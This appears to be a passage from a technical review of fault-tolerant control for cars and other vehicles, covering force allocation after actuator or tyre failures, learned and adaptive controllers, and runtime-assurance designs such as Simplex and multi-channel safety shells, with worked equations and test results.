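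Suppose a car has four wheel motors that can each supply at most 800 N, and it needs 2,000 N in total, or 500 N per wheel. If the front left motor stops, the total falls to 1,500 N and the right side pushes 500 N harder than the left, which turns the car to the left. A simple rule is to switch off the front right motor as well. The car then drives straight, but the two rear motors can supply only 1,600 N of the 2,000 N it needs.

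Allocation across different kinds of actuator does better. The rear left motor gives 800 N and the two right motors give 600 N each, for a total of 2,000 N, with 400 N more on the right than on the left. In Jonasson and Thor's model, 0.13 degrees of steering cancels that imbalance. The steering has ample spare capacity for this on a dry, straight road, but less in a hard bend.

A burst tyre changes how the car itself responds, so redistributing force may not be enough. In the same model, a car whose wheels stay straight becomes unstable when

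$$v^2 > \frac{C_f C_r L^2}{m\,(l_f C_f - l_r C_r)}$$

This can happen only if the bracket is positive. The healthy car has a negative bracket and is stable at any speed. If a burst front tyre halves $C_f$, the bracket stays negative, and the car steers sluggishly and pulls to one side. If a burst rear tyre halves $C_r$, the bracket becomes positive and the car is unstable above 78 km/h. A controller then has to keep correcting the steering to prevent a spin, and a gain tuned for four good tyres may be wrong. In eight of the 23 publications on blowouts in Stolte's survey, the controller responds using only the front steering.

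### Tests on real vehicles

About 20 of the 172 publications in Stolte's survey include a test on a real vehicle, and most of the others rely entirely on simulation. The manoeuvres, speeds and cars differ so much that Stolte considers a general comparison of the methods hardly possible. Stolte asks researchers to test the methods under identical conditions and to report where they fail, since a successful lane change does not show how much worse a fault the method could have handled. Amin and colleagues call for real-time deployment and tests with several related faults at once.

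Comparisons of passive and active control on the same hardware are easier to find for drones. Saied, Lussier and colleagues (2019) flew both on an eight-rotor drone in *Active versus passive fault-tolerant control of a redundant multirotor UAV*. Their passive controller coped with motor failures without fault detection, and their active one redistributed the commands among the healthy motors. Eight rotors provide a lot of redundancy, so this doesn't show that a passive controller would be enough for a car with one steering motor.

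Stolte notes that some electrical faults make a dead motor drag on its wheel, by an amount that depends on speed, whereas many studies assume that the wheel rolls freely. When such a fault occurs, an allocation program that assumes a free wheel would leave the car pulling to one side.

The backup may depend on other parts that can also fail. According to *Design of A Differential Braking Controller Based on Road Reaction Force Estimation* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), earlier work on differential braking took the intended direction from the steering wheel, assuming that a driver was steering normally. The paper's controller for automated driving takes the target turn rate from a camera, so it needs a working camera as well as working brakes.

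Tests can easily leave out detection delay. Jonasson and Thor drove a car without steering torque into a bend of 200 m radius at 70 km/h, and differential braking kept it within a 1 m margin. But the controller began braking at the start of the bend, as if it had detected the fault instantly. Following this bend takes 1.9 m/s² of sideways acceleration. If the brakes can produce 3.3 m/s², 1.4 m/s² is left to bring the car back, and by the lane formula, the correction must take effect within 0.67 seconds. The car took about 0.3 seconds to respond to the brakes, which leaves less than 0.4 seconds to detect the steering failure.

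## Learned controllers that tolerate or adapt to faults

If a car loses its steering in a bend, differential braking can save it only if a monitor detects the failure within a few tenths of a second. Some learned controllers avoid this detection delay because they need no diagnosis. They either use one control law that already works with the fault, or adjust as the vehicle's motion changes. Most of these ideas are older than neural networks, and each learned method has a classical counterpart with similar strengths and weaknesses.

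| Learned method | Classical counterpart | Information about the fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One network trained with random faults | Passive control | None |
| Network that infers hidden properties from recent motion | Parameter estimation | A continuous, implicit estimate |
| Network whose weights change in operation | Adaptive control | Only the tracking error |
| Fault classifier that selects a specialised network | Active control with prepared controllers | An explicit diagnosis |

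### Training with random faults

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, usually in simulation, with a reward for good behaviour. To make the controller tolerate faults, engineers weaken or disable random actuators during training. The training then looks for the control law $\pi$ with the lowest average cost $J$:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{f \sim p}\,[\,J(\pi, f)\,]$$

Here $f$ is a fault (or no fault), and $p$ is how often each occurs in training. Classical passive designs usually guard against every fault in a given set, however rare, so they depend much less on $p$.

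Faults need to be far more common in training than in use, or training can favour a controller that can't survive them. Suppose one controller crashes whenever there is a fault, for a penalty of 100, and otherwise has no penalty. Another survives every fault but follows its path less precisely, for a penalty of 2 on every run. If 1% of training runs contain a fault, the average penalties are 1 and 2, so training favours the controller that crashes. If half the runs contain a fault, the averages are 50 and 2, so training favours the one that survives. In *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, about three-quarters of the simulated robots had one or two failed legs.

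A network with no memory must respond to a given position and speed the same way whether or not a motor is weak. If the network also receives its recent commands and the resulting motion, it can respond differently when a motor is weak. It is then no longer purely passive, because it can use evidence of the fault without producing a diagnosis.

### Inferring the fault from recent motion

Rapid motor adaptation trains a separate network to extract this evidence. Kumar and colleagues developed the method for four-legged robots in 2021, and Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation*, applied it to simulated drones with a weak motor. Training has two phases:

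1. The simulator supplies the drone's true physical properties $\xi$. One network compresses them into a short list of numbers, $z$, and another learns to control the drone using $z$ and the current motion.
2. A third network learns to estimate $z$ from the last second of motion and commands. Training minimises $\|\hat z - z\|^2$, the squared error of its estimate $\hat z$.

In flight, the third network supplies $\hat z$ to the controller, and all weights stay fixed. This is a form of parameter estimation, but the numbers in $\hat z$ have no units or agreed meaning. None has to represent a specific fault, such as "motor 2 at 70%", so they cannot directly trigger a warning.

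The learned controller adds a correction to a PID controller, a standard feedback law that responds to the error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. Kim and colleagues reduced one motor's speed by 10–20%. Thrust grows with the square of speed, so this cut the motor's thrust by up to 36%. The table shows how often each controller succeeded in 100 trials per drone.

| Controller | Drone used in training | Larger drone | Smaller drone |
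| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PID alone | 53% | 55% | 45% |
| With learned correction, convolutional estimator | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| With learned correction, transformer estimator | 95% | 91% | 96% |

A transformer, which relates every part of a sequence to every other part, estimated $z$ with an error about 50 times smaller than the convolutional network's, but its success rate on the first drone was only 9 percentage points higher. This suggests that the controller did not depend heavily on the estimate $\hat z$. A trial without any estimate would show how much the adaptation contributed.

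The definition of success was also lenient, as a drone only had to stay within 17 cm of its target for one second, even if it crashed later. The typical position error is more informative. It was 13 cm with the transformer and 122 cm with PID alone. But the PID controller had no fault handling, so the comparison mainly shows the benefit of handling faults, rather than the benefit of using a neural network to do it.

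Kim and colleagues limited the correction to 20% of the PID command, which restricts both the harm a bad network output can do and how much a good one can help. If a motor turns at 80% of the commanded speed, a 20% increase brings it to $1.2 \times 0.8 = 96\%$ of the intended speed, which produces 92% of the intended thrust. The PID controller has to supply the rest.

Wafi (2026), in *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation*, estimates the fault explicitly. An observer treats the fault as an extra unknown that stays constant from one step to the next. If residuals keep pointing the same way, the fault estimate $\hat f$ gradually moves until it explains them. The controller then subtracts the actuator estimate from its command and the sensor estimate from the measurement:

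$$u_{\text{sent}} = u - \hat f_a, \qquad y_{\text{corrected}} = y - E_s \hat f_s$$

The matrix $E_s$ describes which measurements each sensor fault affects. Wafi proves that the estimation error goes to zero if the fault is constant and there are no disturbances, and stays bounded if the fault changes slowly. A weak motor may not change slowly enough, because a motor at half strength is equivalent to an additive fault of $-0.5u$, which changes as quickly as the command $u$.

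The learned part of this controller is an agent that Wafi trained to control heading on a fault-free drone and then applied to roll and pitch as well. In simulations with up to four simultaneous actuator faults, the complete controller kept following its targets. In a separate comparison, the agent tracked more smoothly than PID. The fault tolerance comes mainly from the observer, which is classical.

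### Changing the controller in operation

Adaptive control changes the control law while the vehicle moves, using the tracking error alone. A small example shows how this works. Let $x$ be the deviation from the desired state, and suppose it grows by itself, like the heading error of a car with a burst rear tyre at high speed. The controller applies $u = -kx$ through an actuator with effectiveness $\lambda$:

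$$\dot x = x + \lambda u = (1 - \lambda k)\,x$$

The loop is stable if $\lambda k > 1$. With $k = 2$ and a healthy actuator ($\lambda = 1$), the deviation shrinks. If $\lambda$ falls to 0.4, then $1 - \lambda k = 0.2$, and the deviation grows by about 22% a second. An adaptive controller can raise the gain whenever there is a deviation:

$$\dot k = \gamma x^2$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets the speed of adaptation. Once $k$ passes 2.5, the loop is stable again and $x$ shrinks. Dividing the first equation by the second and integrating gives the largest deviation, where $x_0$ and $k_0$ are the values when the fault occurs:

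$$x_{\text{peak}}^2 = x_0^2 + \frac{(1 - \lambda k_0)^2}{\gamma \lambda} = x_0^2 + \frac{0.1}{\gamma}$$

| Speed of adaptation $\gamma$ | Peak from $x_0 = 1$ | Time to peak | Final gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.5 s | 4.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.41 | 3.1 s | 3.2 |

A fixed gain of 3 would also have handled this fault. Adaptation becomes more useful as the range of possible faults widens. If the actuator responds after 0.2 seconds, stability requires $\lambda k$ to stay between 1 and about 7.2. A single gain can therefore handle a drop in actuator effectiveness to about 14% of normal at best, with almost no stability margin at either end of that range.

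Actuator limits can make the adaptive rule fail. If $u$ cannot exceed 2, the weakened actuator can push back with at most $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$. From $x = 1$, the deviation then grows at a rate of at least 0.2 whatever the gain, so no rule can bring it back. A slow rule can fail even from a small deviation. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the formula gives a peak above 1 for any nonzero initial deviation, so $x$ passes 0.8 before the gain reaches 2.5, and the actuator can no longer correct it. With $\gamma = 1$, the controller recovers from any initial deviation up to 0.73.

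Fast adaptation has its own problem, because $x^2$ is never negative and the gain can only rise. Sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises it by about 0.01 a second when $\gamma = 1$. With the 0.2-second delay, a healthy vehicle would become unstable after about nine minutes. Engineers can add a dead zone, which stops adaptation when the deviation is small, or a leak, which pulls the gain back towards its normal value:

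$$\dot k = \gamma x^2 - \sigma (k - 2)$$

A leak stops the gain from drifting upwards indefinitely, but after a lasting fault it keeps pulling the gain back towards the value that no longer works. The deviation then settles at $\sqrt{0.5\,\sigma/\gamma}$ instead of zero, which is about 0.22 for $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 1$.

The rule restores stability without detecting the fault, so it gives no warning. A car's planner could therefore keep choosing bends that need the steering's full strength. A monitor could issue the warning when it sees a lasting rise in the gain, such as from 2 to 4.

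### Adaptive controllers in flight

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA flew from 1959 to 1968. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which kept its gains as high as possible by raising them until the control signal began to oscillate at about 0.5 Hz, then lowering them. Pilots generally rated this aircraft at least as highly as the other two. On 15 November 1967 it went into a spin near Mach 5 and later broke up, killing its pilot, Michael Adams.

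Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reconstructed the flight in simulation in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. They represented an electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface, which affected both pitch and roll. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spinning dive, and the adaptive gains began to oscillate, much as they did in the accident. A modern adaptive controller recovered in the same simulation. It calculates how much of the tracking error comes from actuators at their limits and adapts only to the rest, so it avoids raising gains when the actuators can't produce more force.

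The reconstruction is plausible but not conclusive, because the 80% loss is an assumption and the simulation did not reproduce some events. Dydek and colleagues conclude that every X-15 flight would have been safe with their controller, but one simulated recovery cannot establish that. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, describe failures of electrical power and instruments as well as flight control, and conclude that these failures strongly affected the pilot's decisions. A better adaptive law would therefore have addressed only part of the problem.

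Almost 40 years later, NASA used a modified F-15 to test neural networks that adapted in flight. The networks added corrections to a classical controller based on a simplified model of the aircraft. To simulate a fault, the software froze the left stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces that control pitch and roll. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* that a pitch command then produced half the expected pitching force and made the aircraft roll.

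The first version of the adaptation improved the pitch response but tended to make the aircraft oscillate in roll. Burken, Hanson and colleagues report in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that pilots rated precise formation flying with the frozen surface an average of 4 without adaptation and 5 with it, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). One pilot's rating worsened from 4 to 7. There were too few ratings for a firm conclusion, but the flight data also showed the oscillations.

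The cause resembles the weakness of the scalar rule. The networks changed their weights $W$ according to

$$\dot W = -G\,(Z B_a + L\,|Z|\,W)$$

where $Z$ is an error signal, $B_a$ contains the network's inputs, $G$ sets the speed and $L$ is a leak. One of the inputs was the output of the feedback controller, which was calculated from the same error as $Z$. The two usually had the same sign, so their product kept pushing the weight in one direction, just as $x^2$ keeps raising $k$. A delay of 50 to 63 milliseconds between the networks and the flight computer caused errors that adaptation could not remove. The weight grew until the aircraft oscillated, and the oscillation made it grow faster.

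Burken and colleagues removed that input, simplified the dead zones and slowed the learning. In later flights with surface failures, the new version performed significantly better than both the first version and the controller without adaptation. The first version had also helped considerably with a different simulated fault, in which the small wings near the nose made the aircraft less stable.

The pilots also adapted. One pilot's rating for precise flying with the frozen surface improved from 5 on the first attempt to 3 on a later one, without any help from the network. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that the pilot had unconsciously begun to move the stick diagonally to cancel the roll. This left less for the network to improve and changed the signals it learned from. In a NASA summary of the tests, Bosworth mentions an interaction between the two kinds of adaptation. A driverless car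 has no pilot, but a planner that corrects the path while the controller adapts could cause a similar interaction.

### Adapting one layer of a network

Updating every weight of a large network takes time and can erase what it learned in training. Taheri, Chung and Hadaegh (2025), in *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks*, update one layer and keep the others fixed. Their network adds a correction to a conventional controller's command. The network first trains on simulated faults whose ideal correction can be calculated. For example, an actuator producing 40% of its normal output needs 2.5 times the normal command, so the network should add 1.5 times that command.

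To choose the layer, they add small random changes $\Delta$ to each layer's weights in turn and simulate faults that were absent from training. The average causal effect of layer $\ell$ is the resulting change in the size of the tracking error $e$:

$$\text{ACE}_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[\|e\| \;\big|\; W_\ell + \Delta\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\|e\| \;\big|\; W_\ell\big]$$

They select the layer with the lowest value. Random changes in opposite directions largely cancel in the average, so a layer could have a large influence on the error and still score close to zero.

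During operation, the selected layer follows an adaptive law with the same ingredients as the scalar example:

$$\dot W = \Gamma\,\delta\, z^\top - \sigma W$$

Here $z$ is the input to the layer, $\delta$ is the tracking error traced back through the later layers, $\Gamma$ sets how fast the weights adapt and $\sigma$ is the leak. Taheri and colleagues prove that the tracking error shrinks exponentially to within a bound. They assume that some fixed set of weights in this layer would compensate for the fault almost perfectly, and they leave out actuator limits. The bound contains unknown quantities, so the proof cannot be used to check whether a car would stay in its lane.

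They tested the method on a simulated spacecraft that turns using four reaction wheels, which are motor-driven flywheels. One wheel lost 50% of its effectiveness from 10 to 25 seconds, and another lost 75% from 20 to 50 seconds. Updating the fourth of the network's six layers gave a smaller error than updating the first, the fifth or none. They did not test updating the whole network or just the last layer, which is the more common choice. The network has fewer than 1,000 weights, so updating all of them would have taken little compute.

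A second test added a fault monitor whose estimates the conventional controller used to rescale its commands. Estimating the 50% loss as 40% improved tracking, but estimating the 75% loss as 45% made it worse. The theory gives a condition under which an estimate reduces the error bound. For the 75% loss, the estimation error divided by the estimated effectiveness, $0.30/0.55 = 0.55$, is less than the true loss of 0.75, so the condition holds. The guaranteed bound therefore fell even though the actual error rose, which is possible because the bound limits only the worst case.

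### Control laws with a stability certificate

A Lyapunov function can prove that a controller is stable for a whole range of faults. It works like a measure of energy: it is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing as the vehicle moves. For the scalar example, $V = x^2/2$ gives

$$\dot V = x\dot x = (1 - \lambda k)\,x^2$$

With $k = 3$, this is negative for every $\lambda$ from 0.4 to 1, so one fixed gain is certified for all those faults. Finding such a function for a real vehicle is much harder.

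In *Passive Fault-Tolerant Augmented Neural Lyapunov Control*, Grande, Peruffo and colleagues (2024) train a controller and a Lyapunov function together, each as a neural network. Training checks the Lyapunov conditions only at sample points, so a solver then searches the whole range of states for a point that violates them, with and without faults. If it finds one, that point is added to the training data and training resumes. If it shows that none exists, the controller is certified. The method covers partial and total loss of an actuator and jammed control surfaces. In simulations of underwater vehicles, a conventional robust controller used more energy than the learned one and exceeded the actuator limits.

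The certificate applies only to the model, faults and range of states that the solver checked. The search for a controller may also never finish. Masti, Grande and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-tolerant control of nonlinear systems*, remove this second problem by dropping the neural networks from the loop between learner and verifier. Their controller is a fixed matrix of gains with limits on its output, and the Lyapunov function is quadratic. The procedure always ends, either with a certified controller or by reporting that it found none.

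For a vehicle with three thrusters, it produced a controller in under 3 seconds. The controller followed its targets about as well as an aggressive robust controller and had a larger certified region of safe starting states. However, its gains are so high that a forward-speed error of less than 1 mm/s can drive a thruster to its limit. Sensor noise on a real vehicle could make the thrusters switch constantly between full forward and full reverse.

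A version for four thrusters took 71 seconds to design and has much lower gains. Masti and colleagues compared it with model predictive control, which repeatedly simulates the next few seconds and chooses the best commands. The predictive controller reached a new heading in 10 seconds instead of 60, but did poorly when the vehicle started far from its target. It also needed about 150 MB of memory, compared with less than 1 MB, and 42% of the versions they tried ran slower than real time. The predictive controller used a model without faults, so the comparison doesn't show how well predictive control would work if it were given a diagnosis.

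In a more detailed simulation, the vehicle inspected the underwater base of a wind turbine while its thrusters failed completely, one after another, for 60 seconds at a time. It finished the 38-minute mission, although the error in its sideways speed peaked at 36%. The design assumes that only one fault occurs at a time. Masti and colleagues support this assumption with a survey of 205 underwater missions, 11 of which operators aborted because of a single actuator fault.

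### Predictive control with a learned model

Predictive control can also use a diagnosis or a learned model, which makes it well suited to cars. At each step, it solves a problem of the form

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \|x_i - x_i^{\text{ref}}\|^2 \quad \text{with } x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i), \;\; u_{\min} \le u_i \le u_{\max}$$

The controller sends the first command $u_0$ to the actuators and starts again at the next step. A fault can change the limits, the model $f$, or both.

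The classical approach is to diagnose the fault and update the controller's limits and dynamics model $f$ accordingly. Reuter and colleagues use a car controller that lowers the torque, steering-angle or steering-rate limits of each damaged wheel, and the optimisation then shifts work to the other wheels. Similarly, *Adaptive Model Predictive Control of Nonlinear Generic Urban Air Mobility* (2026) describes a simulated air taxi that kept following its path with one rotor at 50% authority. A lower limit represents a motor that reaches its maximum output early. If a motor instead delivers only 60% of every command, $f$ must change too.

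A learned model can supply this change. *Fault Detection and Data-driven Optimal Adaptive Fault-tolerant Control for Autonomous Driving* (2024) combines a fault detector with a Gaussian process that learns from driving data how the car responds. The controller can leave a margin for the model's estimated uncertainty. If a centred car has 0.75 metres between it and the lane line on each side, and its predicted sideways position has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, keeping the predicted position within 0.55 metres of the lane centre limits the chance of crossing either line to about 2.5%. In simulation, the method detected various faults and kept the car on its path.

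A Gaussian process's uncertainty estimate can be misleading just after a sudden fault. With fixed settings, the estimate depends on how close the current situation is to the data, not on whether the data are out of date. If a car had driven through hundreds of similar bends, the model would predict its behaviour in the next one with low uncertainty, even if a tyre had just burst. The controller therefore still needs a fault detector so that it can discard or discount the old data after a fault.

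A network can instead learn to predict only a few physical quantities. *RNN-based linear parameter varying adaptive model predictive control for autonomous driving* (2025) uses a network to predict the tyres' cornering stiffness. Better predictions helped the car follow a demanding track more accurately than a similar controller did. The study concerns ordinary driving, but tyre damage also changes cornering stiffness. An engineer could check a predicted stiffness for plausibility much more easily than a network's weights.

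### One expert for each fault

A robot dog whose hind legs have both failed has to drag itself forward, which is very different from trotting. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* describes a controller with a separate expert network for each of four conditions: healthy, one front leg failed, one hind leg failed, and both hind legs failed. The fault classifier selects the one expert that runs. The training rewards also differ, because a robot that has to drag its body shouldn't be rewarded for keeping it high.

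In a comparison using 8,192 simulated robots, the experts and a single network trained on all four conditions performed about equally well on healthy robots. With faults, the experts earned higher rewards, and the gap was largest when both hind legs had failed. Experts with 32 units per layer performed about as well as a single network with 128.

The researchers also ran the controller on a real Unitree Go2 robot. It crossed rocky ground with all four legs working and again with one hind leg disabled, and crossed flat ground using only its front legs. This demonstration is good evidence that the gaits work outside simulation, but the researchers gave no success rates. The results also do not show how often the classifier chose the wrong expert or whether the robot fell when it did.

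Training a separate expert for each fault scales poorly, because each expert learns only from robots with its own fault. With 16,384 simulated robots and four conditions, each expert has about 4,096 robots. With a healthy state and 20 faults, the number would fall to about 780, before counting combinations of faults. Classical switching between prepared controllers also scales poorly as faults are added.

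### Should learning replace classical design?

The case for replacement is strongest where engineers have no good model of the damaged vehicle. According to the legged-robot study, conventional estimators rely on assumptions about which parts of the robot touch the ground. These assumptions fail when the robot drags its body, so the researchers also used a network to estimate its speed. A trained network can find ways of moving that nobody would have programmed by hand, and it doesn't need to solve an optimisation problem at every step.

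Most of the other controllers described here include a classical component. Kim and colleagues and Taheri and colleagues add network corrections to a conventional control law, Wafi uses a classical observer, and the F-15 ran its networks on top of a conventional controller. This suits cars because a fault leaves most of the equations describing the car unchanged. A weak steering motor does not change the car's mass or the distance between its axles, so learning the one or two altered quantities should take less data than learning to drive the damaged car from scratch.

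Keeping the classical part is a drawback when that part is badly wrong. For example, if a wiring fault reverses an actuator, a learned correction limited to 20% is too small to reverse it back. Without the limit, the network could compensate, but a bad output could also steer a healthy vehicle off course. Raising the limit only after a monitor has detected a severe fault could help.

Direct comparisons do not settle the question, partly because the classical controllers often had no way to handle the fault.

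| Study | Classical baseline | Designed to handle the fault? | Tested on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and colleagues | PID | No | Simulated drones |
| Wafi | PID; the same controller without fault compensation | No | Simulated drone |
| Grande and colleagues | Robust controller | Yes | Simulated underwater vehicles |
| Burken and colleagues | Model-based controller with PID | Only through ordinary feedback | Real aircraft |
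| *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* | None | – | Simulated and real robots |

*Fault Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) leaves flight tests and comparisons with PID, predictive control and other established methods to future work. Those comparisons are worth making because Masti and colleagues succeeded with a fixed matrix of gains. Their controller is easier to inspect than the earlier neural controller, and its certified region compares well with that controller's.

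The evidence favours using learning to improve a road car's classical controller rather than replace it, but almost all of that evidence comes from simulation and from other kinds of vehicle. A fair test would compare a learned controller with a well-tuned classical one on the same damaged car, using the same delayed and sometimes wrong diagnosis. It would also need to include faults that neither design team had prepared for, because adaptation can help most with those.

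## Handing control to a backup and stopping safely

Even an adaptive controller can encounter a fault it cannot handle, and a neural network can make a dangerous mistake when nothing is broken. The car therefore needs a simpler backup controller and a rule for switching to it, an arrangement called runtime assurance. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s for upgrading control software while a system was running.

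A Simplex system has a high-performance controller that nobody has verified, such as a neural network, and a simple one that engineers can prove safe within stated limits. The simple controller might do nothing but brake. A monitor leaves the network in control while the simple controller could still bring the car to safety, and switches just before it no longer could. The monitor doesn't need to diagnose the fault, because it reacts the same way to any fault that brings the car too close to something it can detect, whether the network missed a pedestrian, received a corrupted image or ran on a damaged chip.

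### When to switch

Suppose the backup brakes at $b$ after a delay $t_d$, and a stationary obstacle is at distance $D$. The margin left at speed $v$ is

$$m = D - v\,t_d - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

The network may drive while $m$ is positive. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car covers 4.5 m before the brakes respond and 18.75 m while braking. The car must therefore switch to the backup at least 23.3 m before the obstacle.

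The monitor also has to allow for the time between its checks. If it receives a lidar scan twice a second, the car can travel another 7.5 m between scans, so the monitor has to switch at 30.8 m. At 20 scans a second, the extra distance is 0.75 m.

Now suppose the brakes have lost 40% of their effect and no monitor has detected it. Braking at 3.6 m/s², the car needs 35.8 m to stop. If the backup takes over 23.3 m from the obstacle, the car hits it at about 9.5 m/s, or 34 km/h. The proof that the backup is safe doesn't cover this case because it assumes healthy brakes.

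*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) states that its guarantee assumes that the brakes respond when commanded, that every sensor works, and that obstacles are stationary or moving away. Simplex therefore protects a car much better against software faults than against hardware failures.

One remedy is to always assume weak brakes, but the backup would then take over 12.5 m earlier for every obstacle. A better remedy is to give the monitor an estimate of the brakes' condition. If recent braking shows that the brakes still have at least 80% of their full effect, the monitor can use 4.8 m/s² and switch to the backup at 27.9 m. The backup's safety then depends on a fault detector, a kind of component that Simplex was meant to avoid needing.

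The system also needs a rule for returning control to the network. Once the backup has slowed the car, the margin is positive again and the network could resume driving. If the network then makes the same mistake, the car alternates between driving and braking. Requiring a larger margin, such as 10 m, for returning control than for switching to the backup reduces this alternation. After a serious error, the backup can keep control until the car stops.

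### A backup that takes advice

A cautious backup can make a car almost useless. Bansal and colleagues started from an earlier design, Perception Simplex, in which the safety program detects obstacles by applying fixed geometric rules to lidar data. The rules guarantee detection of an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ whenever

$$y \ge kx + c$$

where $k$ and $c$ depend on the sensor. If $k$ were 0.01 and $c$ 0.2 m, for example, an obstacle 50 m away would have to be at least 0.7 m tall. This distance limits the speed at which the car can guarantee to stop. But the safety program has no information about lanes, so it brakes for a parked car beside the road as if the car were in the way.

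The 2026 version lets the safety program use the neural network's estimate of where the lanes are. The program brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for those in the next lane, and ignores the rest. Safety engineers normally forbid a trusted program to rely on an untrusted one, so Bansal and colleagues worked out when doing so is harmless. The safety program may use outputs that are independent of the obstacle detector it protects against, but not anything the detector depends on, because one fault could then disable both.

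The drawback appears when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Let $f_1$ be the probability that a lane error makes the car behave unsafely, $f_2$ the probability that a missed obstacle does so without a safety program, and $f_3$ the probability that a lane error makes the safety program err.

| Design | Chance of unsafe behaviour if both fail | With $f_1 = 0.5$, $f_2 = 0.8$, $f_3 = 0.5$ |
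| --- | --- | --- |
| Network alone | $f_1 + f_2 - f_1 f_2$ | 90% |
| Perception Simplex | $f_1$ | 50% |
| Version using lane estimates | $f_1 + f_2 f_3 - f_1 f_2 f_3$ | 70% |

If only obstacle detection fails, the chance of a collision is zero with either safety design, which is the guarantee Bansal and colleagues set out to keep. That guarantee does not limit how often obstacle detection and the network's other output fail together. In their test, a single network produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar. Neither output feeds into the other, but one bad image could still corrupt both.

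They ran each design ten times in a driving simulator, with an obstacle that the network failed to detect.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the lane | Routes completed, obstacle beside the lane |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Version using lane estimates | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The completed routes took about 15 seconds with either safety program and 10.5 seconds without one. The roads had no other traffic, and the lane estimates were assumed to be correct.

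In a second change, the safety program sends the network the position of the missed obstacle and requests a new plan before overriding it. The program brakes only if the new plan is also unsafe. The network in the first simulator could not accept such a request, so Bansal and colleagues tested this change in another simulator with a different planner. The car completed 29 of 39 routes with an obstacle in its lane. It succeeded when the planner began to change lanes before the car reached the braking zone, so the benefit depends on the planner responding early.

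### Several complete driving systems

Braking in the fast lane of a motorway is a poor response to a software error. Hanselaar and colleagues designed the Safety Shell, which adds backups that can continue the journey. The car carries two or more complete driving systems, called channels, each with its own perception and planning. Each channel's perception checks every channel's plan, including its own, so three channels make nine checks. Emergency braking remains a last resort.

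An arbiter normally selects the channel that engineers prefer, for example because it drives most smoothly. It considers a replacement only when the last safe intervention time of the current plan has fallen to a limit set for the replacement. A starting value for this limit is

$$\tau_C = \frac{v}{2}\left(\frac{1}{a} - \frac{1}{a_{\max}}\right)$$

Here $a$ is the hardest braking the replacement channel should need, and $a_{\max}$ is the hardest the car can manage. At 20 m/s with $a_{\max} = 8$ m/s², the limit is 1.6 seconds for a channel that should brake no harder than 3.5 m/s² and 1.0 second for one allowed 4.5 m/s². The limit is longer for gentler braking because the channel has to take over earlier.

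In one simulated run, the first channel placed a pedestrian well away from the road, while the second predicted that the pedestrian would step into it. The arbiter left the first channel in control because the last safe intervention time was 1.6 seconds, still above the second channel's limit of 1.5. A tenth of a second later, the first channel had not changed its plan, and the arbiter switched.

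Hanselaar and colleagues compared the design with others at speeds from 29 to 90 km/h. Each cell below gives the share of runs with a collision, then the share in which the car reached its goal.

| Error | Single system | Backup that only brakes | Two channels | Three channels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First channel misses an object | 100%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% |
| First two channels miss the same object | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 0%, 100% |
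| First two channels plan badly around an object they detect | 100%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 50% | 0%, 100% |

The Safety Shell also handled false detections better. When the second channel detected a pedestrian who was not there, the braking-only backup stopped the car, braking at 8 m/s², while the Safety Shell slowed it at only 0.2 m/s².

The three-channel result is less impressive than it looks, because the simulation never let the error affect the third channel. The important figure is how often three real systems would miss the same object, and Hanselaar and colleagues know of no method for measuring how different two channels are. The design can handle a channel whose computer fails or produces a dangerous plan, but not brake or steering failures, since all the channels share the same actuators. These priorities have some support in the reports of supervised road tests that Hanselaar and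 colleagues cite, in which 69% of disengagements came from functional insufficiencies and 14% from faults.

### Commands that are safe now and harmful later

A command can pass every collision check and still lead the car into trouble, for example by taking it past the last exit before a long tunnel when its battery is failing. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes a monitor that simulates the next few steps of a command before the car carries it out. It rejects the command if the car would then be unable to reach its required checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas or finish with the fuel it has.

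Each method was tested in 108 simulated drives with injected faulty commands. Without a monitor, the car completed 44% of its missions. A conventional Simplex monitor didn't change this rate and detected none of the mission faults, because it checked only for immediate danger on the road. A monitor that checked whether the car was currently breaking a mission rule detected 41% of the faults, but the success rate still didn't improve because its warnings often came too late. Looking ahead raised the success rate to 52% with one step, 72% with four and 73% with eight.

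Tsai and Hariri analysed 30 failed drives. The fallback activated in all of them but was not enough to prevent failure. It could only slow the vehicle and keep it in its lane, and 24 of the drives included a failure of basic driving safety. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the weakness lies mainly in recovery rather than detection. That is mostly right, although the monitor detected the mission fault late or never in nine of the drives.

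### The minimal risk condition

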